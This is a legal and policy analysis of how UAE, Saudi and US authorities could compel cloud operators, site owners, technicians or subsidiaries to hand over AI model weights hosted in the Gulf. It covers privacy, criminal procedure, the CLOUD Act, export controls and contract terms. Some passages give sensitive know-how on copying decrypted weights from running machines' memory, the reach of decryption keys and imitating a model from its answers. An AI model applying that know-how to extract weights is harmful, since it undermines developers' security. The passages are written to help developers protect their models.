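Language models can memorize parts of their training text, including names and phone numbers, and repeat them in response to certain prompts. Developers can therefore argue that some weights are personal data after all. The European Union's board of privacy regulators, the EDPB (2024), considered that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous." It told regulators to assess each model separately, including the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* advises companies to document that likelihood.

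The opinion doesn't bind Gulf regulators, but the same argument could be made under Saudi and Emirati law. The Saudi definition covers personal data "regardless of its source or form." The Emirati law describes anonymized data as data that cannot identify a person "in any way whatsoever." That standard is hard to meet for a model that can reproduce someone's phone number.

But winning the argument would not block an order, because both privacy laws make exceptions for the authorities. Article 16 of the Saudi law prohibits some otherwise legal disclosures, such as those that violate professional duties, but exempts disclosures to public bodies for security or judicial purposes.

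A developer might still get two smaller benefits. The Saudi law applies to public bodies when they process personal data, and Article 11 bars them from collecting more than they need. A prosecutor investigating what a model reveals about one person would need its answers about that person, so the developer could object that copying the whole model is excessive. In the UAE, Article 9 requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to report a breach to that customer as soon as it learns of one. Unauthorized copying counts as a breach, so an operator might have to warn the developer if an official copied the model without legal authority, but not if the official had a valid order.

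If a developer insisted that its model's weights were personal data, it could also find it harder to bring home a special version it had trained in Riyadh. Under Article 29 of Saudi Arabia's law, a company that transfers personal data abroad must not harm national security or the kingdom's "vital interests."

### What reason an authority could give

An investigator who wants to know what a chatbot told a user will usually learn more from the chat records than from the weights. But the weights could matter if the case were about the model itself. Article 54 of the Emirati cybercrime law punishes anyone who creates or modifies an "e-robot," a program that runs automated tasks, to spread false news in the country. A prosecutor could claim to need the model to find out whether its developer had trained it for that purpose. The weights could also help settle an accusation that one company had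 copied another's model.

In such cases, experts could often test the model at the data center without taking a copy. Under the Saudi criminal procedure law, as translated by MISA, the parties can submit a report by their own expert (Article 77) and object, with good reason, to the investigator's choice of expert (Article 78). The investigator must rule on an objection within three days, and the expert must stop work until then unless the matter is urgent. If the developer counted as a party to the case, it could object to an engineer from Humain, for example, because Humain is a competitor.

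If officials seize the weights, Article 58 of the Saudi law lets the investigator put a copy in the case file. Saudi investigators may not benefit from seized material "in any way," whereas the Emirati rule punishes people who disclose information from a search to outsiders or use it for their "personal interests." An Emirati ministry that used a seized model for public work might argue that this was neither disclosure to outsiders nor personal use.

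National security is a more plausible reason for demanding the whole model. An agency might want to use the model itself, for example to look for weaknesses in the government's own networks, and a few test answers would not be enough for that. Emirati security agencies reportedly need only perceive a risk, so they might not have to show that the weights prove anything. The Saudi attorney general would have to connect an order under the counter-terrorism law to a crime, though that law defines terrorism broadly.

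A licence inspection gives officials less reason to copy weights. An inspector doesn't need to open customers' files to check that an operator encrypts them. The National Cybersecurity Authority's cloud controls also require Saudi operators within their scope to keep customers' data confidential (2-6-P-1-4), as far as the law requires. An operator could cite that control if an auditor asked for a customer's model.

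In an emergency, the government would probably want the machines more than the files. If it took over a data center to run military or medical software, it might also gain control of any models already loaded there. An emergency decree could specify what officials may take, and the ordinary definitions of data and evidence might then matter little.

### Four orders in the hypothetical case

In the earlier example, an American developer keeps its model's decryption key in the United States, an American cloud company runs the machines, and a local company owns the Gulf site and employs the technicians. Suppose the developer also has a local subsidiary that sells its services, and the authorities can send a valid order to any of these four companies.

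#### The building's owner

The building's owner can let officers in and allow them to remove drives. It may dispute whether it "possesses" machines that belong to someone else, but this would hardly delay the officers, since they could search the building anyway.

The files on the drives would be encrypted, but the authorities could keep them for years in case the key leaked or the developer had made a mistake in its encryption. Changing the keys would not protect the developer, because the old key would still open the old copy.

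An order could also require the owner to keep the machines running, which would be a greater danger to a developer that planned to protect its running model by shutting them down.

#### The cloud operator

The operator has administrator passwords, the software that manages the machines, and probably backups of the stored files. If it also stores the encryption key for the weights in the country, it can decrypt them and hand over a working model. A developer that uses the operator's key service should find out where the service stores the keys and which employees can use them.

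If the decryption key is in the United States, the operator can give officials only encrypted files while the model is not loaded. Once the model is loaded, the operator's administrators may be able to copy the unencrypted weights from memory, though a large model is usually spread across many chips and they would have to collect all the parts.

It is unclear whether an ordinary order could force an operator to do this. Article 76 of the Emirati law requires people to submit items they have, but does not expressly require them to write software or extract anything. The Saudi law also has no express duty to decrypt, but an order to give "access" could include a login to the running machines. Prosecutors in both countries can also appoint experts to do the technical work. An operator could object that it has no express duty to help, but this might only delay the copying.

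#### A local technician

An order to a technician would give officials encrypted drives and perhaps a way to tamper with the machines, such as by attaching a device that records data. If the technician also has a password for the machines, officials could use that too. The operator can limit the damage by requiring a second person, preferably in another country, to approve any access to a customer's system.

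A frightened technician might commit a crime by cooperating without a valid order. Article 9 of the Emirati cybercrime law punishes taking a password without permission with prison, a fine of 50,000 to 100,000 dirhams (about $14,000 to $27,000), or both. Article 5 of the Saudi cybercrime law punishes unlawfully accessing a computer to leak private data with up to four years in prison and a fine of up to 3 million riyals (about $800,000). The technician therefore has good reason to ask for a written order, but may have no chance to consult a lawyer before deciding.

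#### The developer's local subsidiary

A sales office has contracts, customer records and staff laptops, but it doesn't need a copy of the weights. If its employees can't access the model's files or release the key, the subsidiary can't hand over anything that would give access to the model. Both countries' rules on production orders refer to items in a person's possession and don't mention items that a parent company controls elsewhere. The distinction between possession and control also matters for American orders.

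The subsidiary's staff can usually still query the model through the same service that customers use, so officials could order them to provide its answers. With enough answers, engineers could train a different model to imitate some of the original's abilities. The authorities could also detain an executive to pressure the parent company into releasing the key. This would work even if the subsidiary had no technical access.

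### How the location of the key changes the result

The table compares what each recipient could provide under three arrangements, apart from any pressure on the developer in the United States.

| Recipient | Key abroad, model not loaded | Key abroad, model running | Key at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building's owner | Encrypted drives | Physical access to the running machines | Encrypted drives, and any device in the building that stores the key |
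| Cloud operator | Encrypted files and backups | Possibly readable weights from memory | Readable weights |
| Local technician | Encrypted drives | A way to tamper with the machines | Encrypted drives, and the key if the technician can reach it |
| Developer's subsidiary | Business records | Business records and the model's answers | The same, and the key if its staff can release it |

A device that stores a key is an item, so a prosecutor can demand it. A password that exists only in an administrator's head is harder to treat as an item, but prosecutors can question the administrator as a witness. The difference may not matter much in the UAE, because refusing to hand over an item carries the same penalty as refusing to testify. In the UAE government's translation of the criminal procedure law, Article 48 requires police to tell accused people about their right to remain silent, but does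 not require them to tell witnesses the same. The developer is safest if nobody in the host state knows the key or can release it.

Keeping the key abroad does not protect a model that is already running. Even if the developer withdraws the key, the weights remain readable in memory until the machines clear them or lose power. Officers who unplugged the machines during a raid would therefore erase the readable copy. A secret order requiring the operator to keep the machines running and copy the weights would work better.

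Some chips can encrypt the contents of memory so that even a machine's administrators can't read it. They can also report to a server abroad which software is running, and the server releases the key to the model's weights only if the software is what the developer expects. This would make it harder for an operator to install a copying program before the model loads. But the protection depends on chips that the host state can physically reach, and the state's engineers could spend months looking for a flaw in them.

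The developer also needs to decide in advance when to withdraw the key, because Emirati prosecutors might treat withdrawing it during an investigation as concealing digital evidence. Lexis' *UAE* (2022) includes a Gulf News report in which prosecutors reminded the public of the penalties for that offence.

A key that expires every few hours unless the developer renews it would make deliberate concealment harder to prove. The machines would also have to erase the weights from memory when the key expired. A prosecutor could order the operator to disable the erasure, so the server abroad should check that it still works before each renewal. The machines should also erase the weights on their own if the server does not reply.

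## What the US CLOUD Act demands, and what happens when two states give opposite orders

American prosecutors can demand a decryption key held in California, which Emirati and Saudi police cannot reach. Under the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act of 2018 (CLOUD Act), American prosecutors can also demand data that an American operator stores in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. A judge must normally approve a demand for the contents of a customer's files, which is more than Emirati or Saudi law requires. Because the Act expressly covers data abroad, an operator in the Gulf may receive an American order that local law forbids it to obey. It may also receive a local order that it cannot obey without breaking American law.

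### The Microsoft Ireland case

In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States. It refused to hand over the emails, which were on a server in Dublin, and argued that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. The government answered that no officer needed to go there, because Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from the United States.

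The trial court agreed with the government, but a federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2016. It held that the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law behind the warrant, did not apply to data in other countries. The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018. Congress passed the CLOUD Act the following month, prosecutors got a new warrant under it, and the Court ended the case because nothing remained to decide.

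### Which companies and data the Act covers

The CLOUD Act added section 2713 to Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Under this section, a provider must preserve or disclose the data that an order covers if the data is within its "possession, custody, or control," whether it is in the United States or abroad.

Daskal (2026) argues in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* that the Act changed neither the standards nor the process for compelling data, and only made clear that the data's location doesn't matter. Critics often describe it instead as a new surveillance power. Even on Daskal's reading, foreign customers still have reason to worry. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (Balsillie Papers, 2026) concludes from Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate that Canadian data is just as exposed, whatever providers promise by contract.

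The CLOUD Act's disclosure rule applies to companies that let people send and receive messages or that sell storage or computing to the public over a network. This includes a cloud company that rents out machines in the Gulf, but probably not a landlord that supplies only a building, power and cooling. The words "to the public" might also exclude an operator that runs a data center for a single developer, though prosecutors could still send that operator an ordinary subpoena.

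American courts also use the "possession, custody or control" test in civil lawsuits. A company controls a file if it has the legal right to obtain it, and some courts also count the practical ability to get it. The American cloud company in the earlier example would very likely meet the test, because its administrators can copy files from the Gulf site over the network. The local site owner has the drives, but an American court may have no jurisdiction over a company that does no business in the United States.

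An operator could try to escape the test by giving a separate local company sole control of the machines. Some European customers want such arrangements to protect them from American orders. In the Gulf, this would leave an American developer worse off, because everyone able to retrieve the developer's files would then be under the host state's jurisdiction.

The Act doesn't require anyone to decrypt data, so an operator that has only encrypted weights can comply by handing those over. But in 2016, at prosecutors' request, a judge ordered Apple under a law from 1789 to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple objected, the FBI found another way in, and no higher court settled whether a judge can order this. American law is therefore about as unclear as Emirati and Saudi law on whether an operator must build a tool to extract a model.

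### Whether the Act covers a developer's weights

Congress wrote the 1986 law partly for businesses that sent their records to outside computer companies. The U.S. Senate (1986) wrote in its report on the bill that a business's "privacy or proprietary interest in that information should not change" when someone else stores it. Model weights are this kind of proprietary information.

The law's wording also fits model weights. It covers data that a cloud company holds for a customer if the customer sent it electronically, or if a computer produced it by processing what the customer sent. The first condition fits a developer that uploads its weights to Abu Dhabi, and the second fits one that uploads training data and trains a model there. Weights carried in on a physical drive might not be covered. This is an interpretation of the statute, not a court ruling.

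American prosecutors who wanted a developer's weights would have little reason to ask the cloud operator, because they could send the developer a grand jury subpoena. Such a subpoena can require a company to produce documents it controls anywhere in the world. Prosecutors can issue one without a judge's approval, although the developer can ask a judge to quash it as unreasonable. An American developer's own model therefore has weaker protection from American prosecutors than its users' messages do.

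Under Justice Department policy since 2017, prosecutors should normally seek a business's data from the business itself, unless doing so would harm the investigation. Daskal wants Congress to write that policy into law. Without such a law, prosecutors could instead send a demand for a developer's data to its cloud company, and the developer might not learn of it.

The Act matters more for other people's data at the same sites. If a Saudi company trained its own model on an American cloud in Riyadh, US prosecutors could get the model from the cloud company with a warrant, without asking anyone in Saudi Arabia. The same applies to chat records that an American developer keeps for an Emirati ministry.

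### Judges, secrecy and objections

Section 2703, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, requires a warrant for the contents of messages that have been in storage for 180 days or less. For older messages and files in cloud storage, the statute allows orders that are easier to obtain than a warrant if the government notifies the customer. Prosecutors generally get warrants for these too, because a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires one for email.

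To get a warrant, an investigator must swear to facts that give a judge probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime. The warrant must describe what the officers may take. A provider that received a warrant for an entire model could object that a few of the model's answers would be enough. A developer in the Gulf could make a similar objection, but in the United States a judge would hear it.

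The government doesn't have to tell the customer about a warrant, but the provider may do so unless a judge forbids it. Under the heading "Delayed notice," the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* (2018) lets a judge order silence if a warning would probably lead to flight, destruction of evidence or similar harm. Operators in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh cannot be sure they have the right to warn customers that an operator in Texas has by default.

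The CLOUD Act also added a special motion to quash for providers facing conflicting laws in two countries. The provider has 14 days to file and must reasonably believe that the customer is neither an American nor a US resident, and that disclosure would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government." The judge weighs both countries' interests, the penalties the provider faces abroad, the customer's ties to the United States, and whether investigators could get the evidence another way.

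An operator can file the CLOUD Act's motion to quash only when the conflicting law is that of a government that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States and gives providers similar rights to object. Neither Gulf state qualifies, so an operator couldn't use the motion to defend an Emirati or Saudi customer. An American developer's data would also be excluded, because the developer is a US person. The Act preserved the older, less certain practice of comity, in which a court considers another state's laws and interests before enforcing its own order.

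### Agreements with other governments

American law generally forbids providers from giving foreign governments the contents of customers' files. *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits* (2025) calls these restrictions "blocks" and argues that easing them can serve American interests, including the competitiveness of US companies. A foreign prosecutor whose country has no agreement with the United States usually has to ask the US government for legal assistance to get the data, a process that the U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* page describes as strained and slow.

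Section 2523 of Title 18 lets the attorney general and the secretary of state approve an agreement under which foreign authorities send orders directly to American providers. The two officials must certify to Congress that the other country's law strongly protects privacy and civil liberties, and Congress can reject the agreement. The orders must concern serious crime, rest on specific facts, and face review by a judge or another independent authority. They cannot target Americans or people in the United States.

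Only two CLOUD Act agreements are in force. Britain signed one in 2019 that took effect in 2022, and Australia signed one in 2021 that took effect in 2024, according to Lawfare. The Justice Department must reassess each agreement every five years. It has renewed the British one, Lawfare reported, and if the period runs from signature, Australia's reassessment is due this month. Talks with Canada and the European Union have stalled.

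Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia appeared on the U.S. Department of Justice's list of CLOUD Act agreements and negotiations in May. Both would have trouble meeting the conditions for an agreement, because their prosecutors can issue orders without independent review. Even if the United States signed an agreement with the UAE, Emirati prosecutors couldn't use it to obtain OpenAI's model, because the ban on targeting Americans also covers companies incorporated in the United States.

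A partner state can try to stretch the terms of its agreement. Under the statute, an agreement cannot create a duty to decrypt, but Daskal reports that Britain used its agreement to support its decryption demand to Apple. Daskal wants Congress to expressly prohibit this use.

### American national security powers

A comparison that stopped at criminal warrants would flatter the United States. American intelligence agencies also compel companies, with much less involvement from judges.

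Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the broadest of these powers, lets the government order American providers to help it collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the categories of intelligence and the rules for choosing targets and handling data, normally once a year, but it doesn't approve each target. The purpose doesn't have to involve a crime and can be to learn about a foreign government's plans.

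In 2024 Congress expanded Section 702 to cover companies with access to equipment that stores or carries communications. The court had previously ruled that the definition did not cover one company, reportedly a data center operator. Section 702 is temporary, and the 2024 renewal ran to April 2026, though surveillance the court has already approved can continue for a time after a lapse.

Section 702 prohibits targeting an American developer but allows targeting an Emirati ministry that uses the developer's model. The ministry's lawyers could reasonably see American law much as the developer sees Emirati law, as a set of secret powers whose main protections apply to other people.

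Two other powers do not require a judge's prior approval. The FBI can use a national security letter under section 2709 to demand a customer's name and billing records, but not the contents of files. American agencies can also gather intelligence abroad under Executive Order 12333 without going to court for each foreign target. The order does not let them compel a company to help, so they would have to break into a system or find someone willing to help.

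### How the three systems compare

The table compares the usual route to a customer's data under each system, with section 702 as a separate column.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | US warrant to a provider | US section 702 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's approval | Not needed | Not needed; a senior prosecutor approves some orders | Needed for each warrant, but not for a subpoena to the data's owner | A court approves the yearly rules, not each target |
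| Grounds | A criminal investigation | A criminal investigation, including terrorism in a broad sense | Probable cause | Foreign intelligence about non-Americans abroad |
| Notice to the customer | None required for an order to hand over an item | None required for an order to deliver an item | The provider may give it unless a judge forbids it | Only if the government uses the results against the person in a case |
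| Challenge before obeying | No stated procedure | No stated procedure | The provider can ask a judge to quash | The provider can petition the special court |
| Data abroad | Orders refer to items that a person possesses | Orders refer to items that a person has | Anything the provider controls, anywhere | Foreign targets' data that providers can reach |
| Secrecy | Broad confidentiality offences | Broad confidentiality duties | By a judge's order | Standard |
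| Published statistics | No regular official count apparent | No regular official count apparent | Company reports, but no complete official count | Yearly official figures |

The UAE column leaves out the security agencies. Baker McKenzie's *Data disclosure requirements* describes their broader rights, which are the fairest comparison to section 702. Both systems allow secret demands unrelated to any crime. But the American power is set out in a published statute, and a company that receives an order under it knows which court to petition.

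### Laws that forbid obeying foreign orders

A blocking rule forbids a company from obeying another country's order. Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority proposed an unusually direct one for cloud companies in its *Draft Cloud Cybersecurity Controls* (2020).

The draft's strictness depended on how sensitive the data was. For data that the government classed as open, clause 8.3.2.3.2 stated that a provider acting in the kingdom "shall not comply with any laws other than KSA laws" if complying with them would break the draft's requirements. A provider acting outside the kingdom could disclose such data if foreign law compelled it to, but only after making every reasonable effort to contest the demand. In both cases, the provider had to tell the Saudi authorities about the conflict, as far as the law allowed.

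For restricted, secret and top secret data, clause 8.4.2.4.1 extended the ban to foreign "requests" as well as laws. But the provider had to refuse only "to the fullest extent permitted by law," so an American company could have argued that US law did not permit it to refuse a warrant.

The draft would have prevented foreign governments from accessing data in the kingdom while leaving the Saudi government's own access open. Clause 8.3.2.4.1 required providers to report in detail, at least once a year, on their ability to access or decrypt data in the kingdom, or to help someone else do so. For the more sensitive categories, providers needed the authority's written consent to add any such ability. Clause 8.3.2.3.1 banned them from copying a customer's data unless the customer consented or the Saudi authorities requested it.

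During the public consultation, O'Connell thought the authority might revise the draft. It evidently did so before issuing the final controls in October 2020 (National Cybersecurity Authority, 2020). Their table of contents no longer includes the draft's chapter on obligations, which contained all these clauses. The corresponding rule on legal compliance (control 1-3-P-1-1) requires only continuous compliance with Saudi cybersecurity laws.

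The current 2024 controls contain neither a ban on obeying foreign law nor a duty to report on decryption. The 2024 revision did not remove these provisions, according to the National Cybersecurity Authority's list of changes since the final 2020 version, which includes only two deleted controls and one corrected translation. The deleted controls had required cloud companies to run their services, including monitoring and support, from inside the kingdom. Responsibility for such rules moved to the National Data Management Office, so an operator that wants to manage a Riyadh site from the United States now has to check that office's requirements.

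#### The rules that still have this effect

Saudi Arabia's cloud regulations very probably still contain a milder blocking rule, a ban on disclosing customers' data. The ban has an exception for disclosures that Saudi law requires, but an American warrant would not fit it. The 2018 version of the regulations, as published by the legal database CYRILLA, defined customers' content to include "any software, text, files" and other data in any format, which would cover model weights. Sending the data abroad may also need the regulator's consent.

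The UAE appears to have no general equivalent. Its national cloud security policy, which is mandatory for cloud providers and government bodies, tells customers to ensure that their providers "operate within acceptable legal jurisdiction(s)," according to Pinsent Masons' *Security policy supports shift to cloud in the UAE*. A customer could follow that instruction by refusing to use an American provider, but it does not forbid the provider to answer an American warrant. The government's published summary of the UAE Cyber Security Council's *National Cloud Security Policy* covers data sovereignty, "operational sovereignty" and support for legal proceedings. It mentions no such ban, though the full policy could contain one.

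Narrower Emirati rules could block some disclosures. Health rules restrict storing health data abroad without approval, according to Chambers and Partners. In the DIFC, the checks a company must make before giving personal data to a public authority also cover foreign authorities, according to DIFC's *Data Export & Sharing* page. A local administrator who gave the FBI copies of a customer's files could also be liable under the cybercrime law unless an Emirati court accepted an American warrant as authorization.

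### How American courts treat a foreign ban

American courts don't automatically excuse a company from producing information when another country forbids it. The Supreme Court's main guidance comes from two civil cases.

In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company sued to recover property that the United States had seized during the Second World War. The trial court ordered it to produce a Swiss bank's records. Swiss authorities forbade this, and disclosure could have led to prosecution in Switzerland. The company looked for ways to comply and eventually produced more than 190,000 documents, but the trial court dismissed its claim because it had not produced all the records.

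The Supreme Court held that the trial court could order production despite Swiss law. But it reversed the dismissal because the company had acted in good faith and was unable to comply. The foreign ban therefore affected the penalty more than the validity of the order. The trial judge could still draw conclusions against the company from the missing records.

*Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987) arose from the crash of a French-built plane in Iowa. The injured people sought documents from the manufacturers. The manufacturers cited a French blocking statute and argued that the request had to go through an international treaty on evidence. The US Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that the French statute did not take away an American court's power to order production.

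In Aérospatiale (1987), the US Supreme Court told judges to consider comity case by case. They should look at how important the documents are, how specific the request is, where the information came from, whether there is another way to get it, and which country's interests would suffer more. A narrow request for one user's chats would do better under this test than a demand for everything in a Saudi ministry's account.

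Criminal investigators have often won such disputes. In the early 1980s a federal court fined the Bank of Nova Scotia $25,000 a day, for a total of more than $1.8 million, for failing to give a grand jury records from the Caribbean, although Cayman secrecy law restricted their disclosure. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against Chinese banks that withheld records in an investigation of North Korean finances.

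An American operator that receives a warrant for a Saudi customer's files would therefore be unwise to rely on the Saudi disclosure ban alone. It should ask the Saudi regulator for permission, keep the reply, and offer the court whatever it can lawfully produce. Those steps may reduce an American penalty, but they won't protect its staff in Riyadh if it eventually obeys the American court.

### When the host state demands what American law protects

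For model weights, the reverse conflict is more likely. A Gulf authority would order the operator to hand over a model, and the developer would cite an American law that forbids it.

Section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act forbids companies that provide cloud services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' files, with a few exceptions. One exception covers orders from governments that have CLOUD Act agreements with the United States, but none covers an order from an Emirati or Saudi prosecutor. The developer could sue an operator that broke this rule, and the developer's losses might be very large.

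This argument is weaker when the disclosure happens abroad, because American statutes normally apply only inside the United States. The 2018 amendment extended the duty to disclose to data held abroad but did not expressly extend the ban on disclosure. If an Emirati subsidiary gave Emirati officers a file that had never left Abu Dhabi, a US court might decide that American law did not apply. The developer would have a stronger claim if administrators in Seattle had retrieved the file, and writing the ban into its contract would protect it better still.

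The operator could also argue that the host state left it no choice. American courts sometimes excuse conduct that a foreign government compelled, or reduce the penalty for it. In a 1970 antitrust case, a federal court in Delaware excused oil companies that had stopped supplying a customer because Venezuela's government had ordered them to. The defense generally requires a real order, the prospect of severe punishment and a good-faith effort to avoid the conflict. An informal request from an official would probably not be enough, so the operator has another reason to insist on a written order.

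### Whether US export controls cover weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the US export control list for the first time. It required a licence to export unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to most countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

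The rescission became formal only on 19 November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It withdraws the regulations that implemented the rule and notes that the rule "has never been enforced." This should remove the control on weights as well as the limits on chips. The bureau's summary of the new rule describes restrictions on chips, chip manufacturing and data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but none on weights.

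Handing an ordinary commercial model to a Gulf government would therefore probably not breach US export licensing rules. If the weights were already in the country, US rules would class the handover as an in-country transfer, meaning a change of user within a foreign country, rather than an export. Such a transfer needs a licence only if the item, the recipient or the intended use triggers a licence requirement. The rules treat sending a decryption key from California so that officials can read the files much like sending the files themselves.

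A handover could still break the law if the recipient is on a US restricted list, or if the developer knows that the government wants the model for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles. A model built specifically for military use could fall under the State Department's separate arms controls.

The rescission leaves developers with less protection. While weights needed a licence, an American operator could have told an Emirati prosecutor that handing them over without one was an offence under US law. This might not have stopped a determined government, but it would have turned a dispute with one company into one with the US government. For most models, the operator can no longer make that argument.

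Congress or the Commerce Department could restore it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls on weights can still work if applied at the right points, but developers lose control once a model is public. If a host state took a model and published it, those controls would no longer work. A new licensing system could also face a free speech challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building in constitutional protections either way.

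For now, Washington's chip controls give it indirect influence over model weights. The November rule restored licence requirements for advanced chips going to several groups of countries, including Group D:4, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Saudi Arabia has long been in Group D:4, so the Commerce Department can probably still attach security conditions to Saudi chip licences, such as a duty to report any government demand for a hosted model. It has fewer chances to do this in the UAE, where approved buyers no longer need individual licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security has warned that it may downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion of the chip rules, but the warning does not cover countries that take a tenant's model.

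## What contracts and investment protections can and cannot do

US export rules no longer give most developers a legal reason to refuse a Gulf government's demand for their weights, so developers depend more on promises from the data center operator and the host state. A contract can require the operator to refuse informal requests, warn the developer and compensate it for the operator's own mistakes, but it can't override an order from the host state. A promise from the state is worth more because breaking it can lead to an arbitration award, but that award will usually be for money and will come after officials already have a copy of the weights.

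### What cloud companies promise

A developer the size of OpenAI negotiates its own hosting agreement, which is normally confidential. The negotiation starts from the provider's published terms. Microsoft (2025) makes its promises about government requests in a data protection addendum, and AWS (2026) makes its own in its customer agreement, last updated in June.

| Subject | Microsoft's addendum | AWS's agreement |
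|---|---|---|
| When it may disclose | "as required by law" | "as necessary to comply with the law or a binding order" |
| Redirecting officials to the customer | It will try | No promise |
| Telling the customer | Promptly, with a copy of the demand, unless the law forbids it | Yes, unless this would break the law or a binding order |
| Challenging the order | "all lawful efforts," but only for personal data under European privacy law | No promise |
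| Compensation | Only for individuals, in some cases under European law | Excludes the value of the customer's content and caps damages at 12 months' fees |

Microsoft's definition of customer data includes software and files, so it covers model weights. Its promise to challenge orders applies only to personal data, so it would not help most developers, because weights are mostly not personal data. The promise also excludes any step that would expose Microsoft to a civil or criminal penalty. Emirati and Saudi law provide no clear way to contest a production order before obeying it, so a challenge might be no more than a written objection to the prosecutor.

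Another Microsoft term could matter more. The company says it will obey a disclosure law only if that law respects fundamental rights and goes no further than is "necessary and proportionate in a democratic society." A developer could argue that an order issued without a judge's approval fails this test and that Microsoft would breach its contract by complying. But the addendum also says that Microsoft will follow all laws that apply to its services. The company would presumably rely on that sentence if its staff in Abu Dhabi faced arrest.

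Microsoft also promises never to give anyone the platform encryption keys that protect customers' data, and it states no exception for legal orders. But an operator that has the keys can keep this promise and still decrypt the files itself and hand over the readable version.

AWS needs a binding order before it discloses content, but it can close a customer's account immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities." An official with no legal power to obtain a model might therefore still get its developer's account closed. The agreement also excuses AWS from liability if a government order prevents it from providing its services.

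Suppose a developer pays AWS $300 million a year and loses a model that cost $2 billion to train. Under the standard terms, the developer could recover at most $300 million, and probably much less, because AWS accepts no liability for the value of the content. An American customer would normally have to bring its claim in arbitration in the United States, though either side may ask a court to stop the misuse of intellectual property.

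A developer should delete its files before it cancels the service. Microsoft keeps a former customer's data for 90 days so that the customer can retrieve it, then has up to another 90 days to delete it. During that time, the host state could demand the files.

#### Terms worth negotiating

*Notes on the Main Issues of Cloud Computing Contracts* (2019), from the UN trade law body UNCITRAL, warns that some providers reserve the right to disclose data whenever they think it serves their interests. It suggests allowing disclosure only when a court or other state authority orders it. If the law prevents the provider from warning the customer beforehand, the contract can require notice immediately afterward, along with a log of every request.

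A developer with enough bargaining power could ask for more, such as a duty to accept only written orders and have lawyers abroad review them. The operator could also agree to suspend the service without penalty when the developer withdraws its keys. An operator can refuse a request more easily if it can point to a contractual duty, and an official who asked informally may decide that a formal order is too much trouble.

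### Why the contract does not bind the state

Under the civil codes of both countries, a contract cannot impose duties on someone who did not agree to it. The UAE's rule is Article 227 of *Federal Decree by Law No. (25) of 2025* (2025), which replaced the 1985 code on 1 June 2026. The Saudi rule is Article 99 of the Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers' *Civil Transactions Law* (2023).

A contract with an operator does not bind prosecutors, even when the state owns the operator. Saudi Arabia's code treats the state and a company as separate legal persons, so a contract signed by Humain would not bind the attorney general. Similarly, a contract signed by G42 would not bind Emirati prosecutors.

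Both codes allow a company to promise how someone else will act. If G42 promised a developer that no Emirati authority would demand the developer's model weights, the authorities could ignore the promise, but G42 might have to pay compensation (Article 228 of the UAE code; Article 100 is the Saudi equivalent). A developer may therefore benefit more from an operator's promise to pay compensation if the state takes the model than from a promise to stop the state from taking it.

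Suing the official who copied the data is unlikely to work, because the Emirati and Saudi codes both protect public servants who reasonably believed they had to obey an order. An Emirati court can instead award compensation against whoever was responsible, which might mean suing the government in its own courts.

### Mandatory law and public order

Mandatory rules apply whatever the parties have agreed. Article 34 of the Emirati code gives them priority over any contract term, and Article 184 voids any term contrary to law or public order. A clause that forbade an operator to obey a valid prosecutor's order would almost certainly be void. The rest of the contract would survive unless a party asked a court to annul it and showed that it would not have signed without that clause. Annulment would release the developer from the contract but would not retrieve the weights.

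Saudi law reaches the same result through Articles 72 and 74. Article 1 also says that the code does not affect more specific laws, which include the criminal procedure and counter-terrorism laws. The International Bar Association's *The Saudi Civil Transactions Law* emphasizes that parties cannot contract out of the code's rules on lawful subject matter.

If an order makes it impossible for the operator to keep its promise, both codes release it from that duty. The rest of the hosting contract should continue, because an order to copy one model would not stop the operator from providing machines and electricity. In Saudi Arabia, non-disclosure clauses generally remain in force after the contract ends (Article 113), so an operator that had lawfully given a model to an investigator would still have to keep it secret from everyone else.

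The damages cap in a developer's contract may not apply if the operator hands over the weights without a valid order. Article 257 of the Emirati code voids any term that limits liability for a "harmful act," roughly a tort in English law. A developer could argue that an administrator who copied its model as a favor to an official committed such an act. The code normally applies Emirati law to harmful acts in the UAE (Article 20). An operator would answer that the parties had agreed to settle every dispute under another law and in another place, as AWS's terms provide.

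### Choosing a foreign law or a free-zone court

Emirati law lets the parties to a contract choose its governing law, but an Emirati court will not apply a foreign rule that conflicts with public order (Article 29). Article 3 now defines public order to include the mandatory rules in Emirati legislation. Chambers lists governing law among the areas where the new code makes its most significant practical changes.

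The new definition could also affect arbitration, in which the parties choose private judges to decide their dispute. Courts in most countries will enforce the resulting award, but they may refuse if it violates public order. Wolters Kluwer's *Public Policy Redefined in the United Arab Emirates* explains that Emirati courts used to distinguish rules that protect society as a whole from mandatory rules that mostly protect individuals, and only the first kind justified rejecting an award on this ground. If judges now treat every mandatory rule as public order, they will reject awards more often, and they can do so without either party asking.

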